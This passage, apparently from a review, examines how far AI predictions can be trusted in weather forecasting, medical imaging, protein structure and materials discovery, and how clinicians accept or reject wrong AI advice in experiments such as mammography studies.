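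*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that which type of model scores better also depends on how the researcher weighs errors. Physics-based models usually score better if the researcher counts only the extremes that happened, and AI models generally score better if the researcher penalizes false alarms more than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically corrected the single forecasts before scoring them, and found that the AI forecasts were the most informative in most settings.

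The heat results are consistent with the storm experiment. Temperatures that would set a record in London occur in southern Spain in many summers, so a model could learn about such heat from other places, much as FourCastNet learned from storms in another ocean. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out failures on weather beyond anything in the training data.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext 2, under its research name FGN, on tropical cyclones from 2025. It predicted location better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the physics-based ensemble predicted more accurately. Forecasters should therefore prefer the AI for a storm's location but be wary of its estimate of wind speed.

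### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups in medical images

Software that reads medical images can fail in ordinary use because of shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the disease. The system scores well on test images from the same source as its training data but fails on images where the feature and the disease don't occur together.

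*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives an example involving two hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, and a neural network could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from. The researchers measured performance by the chance that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. On the combined images, ranking patients only by hospital scored 0.86 on this measure. A network trained on images from both systems scored 0.93 on new images from them but only 0.82 at a third hospital.

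Sometimes the failure affects a subgroup that nobody has labelled. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up on later X-rays, so many images labelled "collapsed lung" show patients already being treated. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of a system that scored 0.87 overall on the same measure. The system scored 0.94 for patients with a collapsed lung and a drain, but 0.77 for those without a drain, who most need the diagnosis. The dataset did not record drains, so a radiologist had to identify them before anyone could see the difference.

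Newer systems still have this problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested AI models that had matched experts at reading chest X-rays. Compared with radiologists, the models consistently underdiagnosed disease in marginalised groups, and more so in people who belonged to more than one such group, such as Black women. The models' internal representations also contained a good deal of demographic information. The models could have used this information as a shortcut, but its presence does not prove that they did.

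Wang and colleagues note that even the best image classifiers remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to cause a mistake. A shortcut can also mislead a radiologist without any tampering. This can happen when a patient arrives before treatment, or when a hospital installs software trained on another hospital's patients.

### How a calibrated score can mislead

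The system's stated confidence may not fall in such cases, even if the system is well calibrated overall. In an invented example, the software gives each of 1,000 X-rays a 90% chance of showing a collapsed lung.

| | Images scored at 90% | Collapsed lung present | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 900 | 864 | 96% |
| Without a drain | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The score is exactly right on average but badly wrong for patients without a drain, and an ordinary audit would probably miss this. If the hospital checked 100 of these images at random, it would find about ten errors, as the score implies. About six of those errors would be among the ten or so patients without a drain, but the auditors would notice only if they separated the two groups.

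Suppose an emergency department installs the same software, and half of the images it scores at 90% come from patients without a drain. Only 66% of those images will show a collapsed lung (the average of 96% and 36%). The software still reads each kind of image as well as before, so the distribution shift alone has made its score misleading.

Calibration can fail even without a hidden subgroup if the disease becomes rarer. Suppose half the patients on a ward are ill, and a certain score correctly indicates a 90% chance of illness. That score is then nine times as common among the ill as among the healthy. In a clinic where only one patient in ten is ill, healthy patients outnumber ill ones nine to one. The two ratios cancel out, so a patient with the same score has only a 50% chance of being ill.

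KataGo's network learned to predict the results of games against itself, so a win estimate of 99% could be accurate for those games and still be useless in a position they almost never produce. A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a human would not catch such an error.

Wessel and colleagues measured the same problem in weather forecasts. Temperatures in the top tenth for the place and season occurred 1.14 times as often as the European physics-based ensemble predicted three days ahead, and record temperatures occurred 1.48 times as often. A standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, made the ensemble's overall spread about right but overcorrected the extremes, so that records occurred only 0.72 times as often as predicted. Records occurred about 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, so a system can be well calibrated on rare events, at least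 those in the year tested.

A hospital can recalibrate its software too, but it needs reference-standard results from enough of its own patients in each relevant group. To recalibrate for patients without a drain, someone must first suspect that the drain affects the software's performance.

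## Predicted protein structures and materials compared with laboratory measurements

A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, uses the order of the residues to predict the position of each atom, and it is far more accurate than earlier programs. Nobody can work out the shape by inspecting the order of the residues, so there is no human expert performance to compare AlphaFold with. The alternative to predicting the shape is to measure it.

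Researchers usually determine a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and record how the rays scatter. The recording lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the structure, and researchers often recover it by starting from a similar structure. The result is an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are. The researchers then build a model of the atoms to fit the map and deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

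### What AlphaFold's two confidence scores claim

AlphaFold gives each residue a score out of 100, called pLDDT. The score predicts how closely the residue's distances to nearby atoms would match those in the measured structure. Users treat scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores of at least 70 as moderate to high.

pLDDT describes local accuracy because the test considers only nearby atoms. Many proteins consist of several compact parts, called domains, joined by flexible links. Every residue in two domains can correctly receive a high pLDDT even when the predicted angle between the domains is wrong.

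The second score, predicted aligned error (PAE), covers relative position. For each pair of residues, it estimates how far out of place one would be if the predicted and true structures were aligned at the other. The unit is the ångström (Å), which is a ten-millionth of a millimetre; two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. If the PAE between two domains is high, a biologist should not draw conclusions from their predicted arrangement.

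Neither score is the probability that a structure is right, so a pLDDT of 90 doesn't mean that nine in ten such residues are correct. The scores also don't measure whether the protein keeps its predicted shape when it binds a drug that was not part of the input. A chemist who concludes from a pLDDT of 95 around a pocket that her drug will fit is overtrusting the score.

### Checking predictions against the X-ray data

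Researchers usually judge a predicted structure by comparing it with the deposited model. But people built that model, and parts of the density map they worked from may have been unclear, so when the two disagree the prediction could be the better one. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this by comparing both with the X-ray data, using 102 high-quality density maps. They made these maps with the help of AlphaFold predictions and without any information from the deposited models, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

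The deposited models fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. AlphaFold is therefore the best available guide when there is no measurement, but it does not replace measurement.

Even laboratory measurements of the same protein normally disagree somewhat, because the protein can settle into slightly different shapes when it packs differently in a crystal. To measure this disagreement, the researchers compared 926 pairs of structures in which the same molecule had formed two kinds of crystal. The table gives the errors in the position of each residue's central carbon atom.

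| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Share of residues tested | Median error | Share with error above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same molecule in two kinds of crystal | | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Errors rise steadily as the score falls, so the score is informative. Even in the top band, though, the median error is about twice the difference between two crystals. A residue scoring below 70 is nearly eight times as likely to have an error above 2 Å as one in the top band, but the top band contains so many residues that, on these figures, it accounts for about two thirds of all such errors. A biologist who double-checked only the residues scoring below 90 would therefore miss most of them.

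Some of these confident errors are not failures of pLDDT, because Terwilliger and colleagues lined up whole chains. A misplaced domain therefore counts as an error for all its residues, even if each is in the right place relative to its neighbours. Distances between nearby atoms were typically off by 0.1 Å, the same as between two crystals. Distances of about 50 Å were off by 0.7 Å, compared with 0.4 Å between crystals. When the researchers smoothly bent each prediction to remove the large-scale distortion, the typical difference across a whole chain fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å, the same as between pairs of crystals after the same treatment.

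Bending the predictions raised their average correlation with the maps only to 0.67, well short of the deposited models' 0.86. In a coral enzyme, for example, AlphaFold misplaced six consecutive residues despite a pLDDT above 90, while the deposited model followed the map closely.

Side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone, were another source of local error. They matter to drug designers because many of them touch the drug. The researchers attached AlphaFold's side chains to the measured backbone so that backbone errors could not affect the result. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. Errors were no rarer in the parts biologists care about most. Of the 733 residues that the original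 papers discussed by name, 53, or 7%, had side chains that were incompatible with the data.

A typical user may get less accurate predictions than these figures suggest, because only 36% of residues across all human proteins have a pLDDT above 90, and 42% are below 70. Many of the low scores probably belong to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The two lowest bands in the table contain few residues, so their error rates are less certain.

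### Why confident predictions differ from the measured structure

The version of AlphaFold that Terwilliger and colleagues tested doesn't account for ligands (smaller molecules that bind to a protein), metal ions, chemical modifications or the surrounding conditions, all of which affect a protein's shape. An enzyme that closes around its ligand has at least two shapes, so a prediction that matches one won't match the other. In one of the 102 maps, a break in the density suggests that the chain moves between several positions. AlphaFold's prediction doesn't match the main position but may match a rarer one, so the mismatch isn't necessarily an error.

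Partner molecules can also affect a protein's structure. One protein in the sample forms a pair in which two copies exchange parts of their chains. AlphaFold, given only one copy, predicted a single compact chain.

How much these errors matter depends on the use. A biologist comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å, can usually ignore an error of 1.1 Å, but a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket cannot. In tests on known drugs, AlphaFold 2 models gave less accurate binding positions than measured structures did. A chemist who dismissed predicted structures because of those tests would still have been underrelying on them. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* recounts that when researchers searched for new ligands with both kinds of structure, the two searches found ligands of similar number and quality.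 One possible reason is that the predictions capture other shapes the protein really takes.

Crystallographers expose many of AlphaFold's errors when they use its prediction as the similar structure they need to recover information lost in the X-ray recording. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, this has worked even when every starting structure from the Protein Data Bank had failed. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* describes the steps in one widely used software package. The researcher trims the prediction, splits it into domains, positions them in the crystal and then uses validation tools to find and fix problem areas. A wrong side chain does little lasting harm because the researcher can check it against the X-ray data. A biologist who plans a year of experiments around an AlphaFold structure has no such data until the experiments fail. The reviews describe good practice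 but don't show how often people follow it.

### Drug binding and resemblance to the training data

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, supplies some of the missing context by predicting a protein and a ligand together. Several newer programs also use this method, called co-folding.

AlphaFold 3 builds a structure by gradually refining random noise, and it sometimes produces compact folds for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually drew those stretches as long loose ribbons, which experienced users could recognise. The developers acknowledged this problem when they released AlphaFold 3, and reduced it by adding AlphaFold 2-style predictions to the training data. They also noted that the invented folds usually have very low confidence scores. Users can therefore still identify most of them by checking the scores, but the picture alone is a less reliable guide than it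 was with AlphaFold 2.

For drug designers, the main output of co-folding is the ligand's position and orientation, called its pose. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are within about 2 Å of their measured positions on average. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* notes that AlphaFold 3 met this standard in 80.5% of cases on a common benchmark, and in 93.2% when researchers specified the binding pocket. But it describes a persistent worry that such benchmarks contain cases too similar to the training data.

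Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, examined that worry with Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 measured complexes released after the programs' training cutoff. They concluded that four leading programs "largely memorize ligand poses" from their training data. Chemists go on studying the same proteins with related molecules, so a complex released after the cutoff may still resemble earlier ones, and a fair test has to measure that similarity too. *Integrating Machine Learning into Free Energy Perturbation Workflows*, a review, reports that co-folding beats older methods in favourable cases. Co-folding does better on common ligands that appear in many measured structures, and struggles with drug-like molecules that are poorly represented in the training data.

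*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four existing programs on 90 ligands from the part of Runs N' Poses least like the training data. Each program generated 25 poses per ligand, and the researchers evaluated the pose with the program's highest confidence score. Success rates ranged from 16% to 29%, so a chemist working on a new kind of drug who expected 80% would be badly misled.

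The programs' confidence scores were little help in these cases. Choosing the most confident pose did about three percentage points better than the average of all 25 for AlphaFold 3, but about two points worse for another program, OpenDDE. With only 90 ligands, these differences could easily be due to chance. *Pyrite* (2026) likewise found that the confidence scores of three other programs barely beat chance at ranking poses for the same ligand. Its developers have a competing program, and they also found that the three programs' poses varied less than their own program's, which may leave less for any score to rank. Neither result measures how well confidence separates easy ligands from hard ones.

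Disagreement between repeated predictions may also be a warning sign. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) studied sets of 25 poses for 2,371 combinations of protein and ligand, and concluded that agreement between poses indicates accuracy. Comparing poses requires no laboratory work, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the poses share.

One would expect shared mistakes of this kind from programs that have learned where ligands usually go without learning why. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tested for this by altering the residues that line a binding pocket, or the chemical groups on the ligand, until binding should have become unfavourable. A program that captured the physics ought to have moved the ligand. In some cases the programs moved it part of the way, but they consistently tended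 to keep the original position, even where atoms would clash or electric charges would repel each other. The researchers designed these cases to expose the weakness, so the results don't show how often it occurs with ordinary proteins.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, which used a large set of real measurements to compare co-folding with a conventional docking program. Docking searches for the best fit between a ligand and a measured protein structure. AlphaFold 3 put 94% of the ligands in the right area of the pocket, compared with 83% for docking, and the study found that co-folding could accurately reproduce the poses of ligands unlike those in the training data. However, putting a ligand in the right area is easier than getting its pose right, and one cluster of AlphaFold 3's poses was about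 4 Å off, twice the usual limit for a correct pose.

These results are compatible with the programs relying heavily on training examples. All 557 complexes involve Mac1, a single coronavirus enzyme, and a program may have learned about its pocket from earlier structures even if the ligands were new. A chemist extending work on a well-studied protein therefore has good reason to prefer co-folding to docking. If both her protein and her molecule are unfamiliar, she should treat a predicted pose as a guess until someone measures it.

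### The A-Lab dispute

The laboratory measurements used to check AlphaFold are independent of its predictions, but at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, software also interpreted the measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

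The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated materials. Machine-learning models proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and recorded how the product scattered X-rays. Other models identified the compounds in the product, and a separate program checked the result by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the X-ray pattern a proposed compound should produce, then adjusts details such as the spacing of its atoms until the pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the sample, the laboratory recorded a success.

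The refinement program had little training for such a varied task. According to their supplementary notes, Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight X-ray patterns from samples of one compound, then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. Training rewarded the program for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns in few steps. But different compounds can have nearly identical patterns, so a close match does not prove that the proposed compound is correct.

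Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the results by hand and concluded that none of the materials was new. Much of their argument concerns disorder. A crystal is disordered when two elements, such as magnesium and nickel, share the same set of positions at random, and ordered when each element always occupies its own positions. Standard calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a position, so the Materials Project lists only ordered versions. A compound that chemists have known for decades in disordered form can therefore appear in the database as a new, ordered one.

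One target was an ordered oxide of magnesium and nickel, which the team obtained only after regrinding and reheating the sample by hand. The ordered version should produce an extra peak in the X-ray pattern, but the peak was missing. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, which chemists have studied for many years. A missing peak can rule out a proposed structure even though it may hardly change the overall measure of fit.

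X-ray measurements could not always distinguish a predicted material from a known one. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost identically, so the predicted ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony has nearly the same X-ray pattern as a disordered compound reported in the 1980s. Telling the two apart would require another kind of measurement, and since the known compound explained the data, there was no reason to claim a new one.

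Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes, and many samples had more than one.

| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the data very poorly | 18 |
| The team had fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A disordered version was known, and nothing showed that the sample was ordered | 24 |
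| The compound had been correctly identified but was already known | 3 |

The researchers who reanalysed the results accepted that the laboratory had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, a success rate of 5%, compared with the 71% in the original paper. Other chemists had reported all three materials between 2021 and 2023. The researchers did not claim that their own interpretations were definitive, because they did not have the raw data and had to reconstruct the patterns from published graphs.

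Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reported that he agreed a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He also posted further data that he argued confirmed the compounds. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, said the automated refinement was at "completely novice human level". Both sides therefore accepted that the software was worse than an expert at this task, and the reason to rely on it was speed.

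Szymanski and colleagues replied formally in a 2026 *Author Correction*, saying that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They had re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis. The corrected paper reports a success rate of 36 out of 57 (63%) and says that in each of the 36 cases the pattern could be fitted satisfactorily only if the target was included.

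The two success rates differ so much partly because the two groups count different things. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the sample contains either the ordered version or a partly disordered one, so the most common problem in the table is no longer an error. That definition is reasonable for judging whether the robots can make roughly the intended kind of compound, but it cannot support a claim of discovery when the disordered version was already known. The disagreement over the very poor fits is harder to resolve from the published accounts, because each side says its own reading explains the data better.

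The claim of novelty did not hold up, and it could have been checked without new equipment. Leeman and colleagues recommend asking whether known compounds could explain a pattern before concluding that a new one is present. The A-Lab's procedure mainly tested for the presence of the target. Anyone who accepted its results without considering the alternatives made an error of commission, and by the critics' count these errors were common.

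Human analysis of a predicted material can also be wrong. In January 2025, Microsoft researchers announced MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures, and reported making one of the materials it had proposed, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that this material is essentially a disordered compound first reported in 1971 and already listed in the data the researchers used to check for novelty. The match was hard to see because the model had proposed an ordered version, and because the structure the researchers reported for their sample looks different from the known one until it is rotated by 90 degrees.

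The Microsoft researchers' refinement also described atoms that do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorted their estimate of the composition. Juelsholt's own analysis fits the data better and gives a composition closer to the known compound, though he cautions that this composition may also be inaccurate because the paper did not describe the instrument. Among MatterGen's other published predictions, the only previously reported compounds he found were some disordered iron oxides, a problem the developers had acknowledged.

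## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice from AI

To measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice from AI, researchers give them cases with known answers, along with advice that is wrong in some of the cases. Researchers can learn from laboratory measurements how often a system is wrong, but not how often people accept its errors. For the wrong advice, they either invent it or use real mistakes made by a working system.

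Some of these experiments have the same clinicians judge the same cases twice, with and without advice, several weeks apart so that they forget the images. The change in accuracy is then the effect of the advice, unless practice or tiredness also played a part. A quicker design uses each case once, always with advice, and compares accuracy when the advice was right with accuracy when it was wrong. This comparison can exaggerate the harm done by wrong advice. Suppose a radiologist is right on 65% of cases without advice, 80% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered her accuracy by 15 points, but the comparison gives a difference of 30 because correct advice also raised her accuracy by 15.

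### Wrong ratings for mammograms

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had suggested a rating for each image, but there was no such system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

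| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

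Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how much wrong suggestions hurt and how much right ones helped. Not every wrong rating would have affected a patient, because the two lowest ratings for a complete examination, "negative" and "benign", both lead to routine screening.

Two later experiments also found that experience protects people from wrong AI advice, though to different degrees. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one experiment, in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, first alone and then with AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The least experienced readers made a biased decision in 41.7% of the altered cases. The most experienced still did so in about one in six, even after the researchers added heatmaps meant to explain the AI's ratings.

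In the other experiment, reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents made 150 assessments with accurate estimates of cancer risk and 150 with deliberately wrong ones. They chose the right management for the patient 84% of the time with accurate estimates and 67% with wrong ones. Performance fell among residents early in their training but was stable among advanced residents.

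### Cancers the software missed

Most of these planted errors are wrong suggestions that the reader might act on. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also tested errors of omission, using a commercial system's real mistakes. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same images with Lunit, a system that marks any area it scores at 10 or more out of 100. Biopsy results or three years of follow-up showed which women had cancer.

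The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when they read alone and 39% when they used the AI.

The software had also wrongly marked the images of 14 healthy women, yet the readers raised fewer false alarms when they used it. They correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without the AI. The AI put three marks on the same image, with scores between 10 and 35, and only two readers marked an area for recall when they saw them. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

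The readers therefore became less willing to recall women in both groups, whether clearing them was wrong or right. This fits the explanation Alberdi and colleagues gave for older software, that a reader who is unsure about a case waits for a prompt and so raises her threshold for recall.

Taib and colleagues emphasise a different explanation, that the readers searched less thoroughly. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes settled on a point 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That 6% drop seems too small to explain why, with the AI, they missed nearly half the cancers they had found alone, unless the lost glances would have landed on the tumours.

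The readers always did the unaided reading first, so something else might have changed between the sessions. But the researchers quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) found no change in the readers' gaze when the AI was right, so a general change in how they searched is less likely. The researchers also acknowledge that the readers had little experience with the AI. With more practice, readers might learn not to take an unmarked image as reassurance, or they might come to rely on the AI more.

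Other experiments have found that AI helps radiologists. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes one in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate and spent more time looking at areas that contained tumours. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* points out that a week after the study by Taib and colleagues, the same journal published one in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of specialists.

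Pesapane, a breast radiologist, thinks the person reading alongside the AI explains the difference. The choice of cases may also explain much of it. Taib and colleagues deliberately chose cases so that the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers. They therefore measured what happens when the software fails, but whether it helps overall depends on how often it fails.

### Moving part of the way towards the AI

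A clinician can also move towards wrong advice without adopting it. In an experiment on tumour cells, Rosbach and colleagues measured such shifts separately from reversals, in which an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. The reversal rate was 7%, close to the 6–11% that earlier studies found in other medical specialties.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information, typically the first one a person receives. Psychologists often measure the pull of advice with the "weight of advice":

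(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved halfway towards the advice, so its weight is 0.5. The weight would be zero if she ignored the advice and one if she adopted it. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. In one earlier study of cancer risk, general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first answer did.

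An expert overtrusts the AI only if she gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies. If the AI is as accurate as she is and their errors are independent, she should move her estimate halfway to the AI's, so a large shift is not necessarily a mistake. These experts' estimates improved overall.

The experts relied more on the AI when they were hurried. They didn't abandon correct estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger when they did. Only part of the extra reliance may be overtrust, because an expert whose own estimate is rushed has a good reason to lean more on the AI.

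### Physicians who could see the outcomes

In most of these experiments, participants did not learn after each case whether the advice had been right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used two online experiments with 223 physicians to test whether doctors stop following bad advice once they see the results.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels had no bearing on recovery. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

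Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
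| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and came to believe them. In the first experiment, their own decisions helped make the labels look right. At the rates in the table, a physician would treat about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. She would see about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. If she compared only these totals, the labels would seem to work. To discover that they didn't, she would have to compare the treated patients in the two groups.

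Even that comparison would not have been decisive, because with so few patients, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 15 points or more over a quarter of the time. A physician who believed somebody had validated the classification could reasonably have kept using it. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians probably did believe this, and that deferring may have been a sensible response to an unfamiliar disease.

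The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. Each physician would have seen about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones recover at roughly the same rate. That is strong evidence against a large benefit, though only weak evidence against a small one. They still rated the drug at about 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients. Some physicians may have focused on the 70% of treated patients who recovered and ignored what happened to the untreated ones.

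In the first experiment, physicians who liked AI or found the system reliable were no more likely to act on its labels. But the International AI Safety Report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI, and those who viewed AI favourably were less likely to correct its mistakes. People also corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

### Clinicians who reject good advice

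These experiments do not show that clinicians generally trust AI too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for some cases and withheld them for others. The predictions did not consistently improve the radiologists' diagnoses. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they failed to allow for the overlap between its evidence and theirs. The second mistake is the double-counting that Amin and colleagues built into their model. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case either to a human or to the AI than to have them share it.

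Research on algorithmic advice more broadly also finds underreliance. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that 75% of studies find algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use such advice, and that this aversion is strongest among people with high expertise. The experience that protects radiologists from wrong suggestions may therefore also lead them to reject correct ones. An experiment that reports only what happens when the AI is wrong cannot detect this problem.

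In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the human was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

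This second result, in which the pair does worse than the AI alone, is evidence of underreliance. Someone who always deferred to the AI would match it, so anyone who does worse must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. Overtrust can't explain this result, though it can explain why a pair does worse than a human who is better than the AI.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments and attributed the poor average to insufficient attention to human learning in their design. That may be right, but the physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues received feedback after every patient and still drew the wrong conclusion. Feedback is less useful when doctors' own decisions determine what they see.

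The evidence from medicine alone is somewhat more favourable. Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinician-AI pairs outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. An opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, gives figures for what appears to be the same analysis. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than those without it, but fewer than half of the pairs did better than both the clinician and the AI working alone.

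A clinician can therefore do clearly better with AI than without it, and still do worse than the AI alone. Which comparison matters depends on whether the AI could realistically be used alone.

### What jurors think of overruling AI

Clinicians may also have legal reasons to agree with AI. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises an experiment in which potential jurors were more inclined to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told the managed-care journal AJMC (2026) that people tend to think AI is more accurate than it is, which could help explain the result. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were more lenient.

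A follow-up experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, tested whether the order of the radiologist's work matters. According to its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. About 75% sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

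In both versions the radiologist was wrong to disagree with the AI, so this second experiment did not directly compare agreement with disagreement. Together, though, the two experiments suggest that a radiologist who dismisses a flag takes a legal risk she would not face without the AI. If she is afraid of being sued, she might recall a woman she believes is healthy. That would catch some cancers she would otherwise have dismissed, but would also send more healthy women for tests. The experiments cannot predict what real juries will do. AJMC adds that nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI fails to detect the abnormality.

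### How well the results carry over to clinics

The advice in these experiments is wrong far more often than a good system's would be. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the images correctly without help, then based on the figures in the table, the suggestions would have improved their overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a third were wrong. If only 1% had been wrong, they would have given the right rating about 82% of the time.

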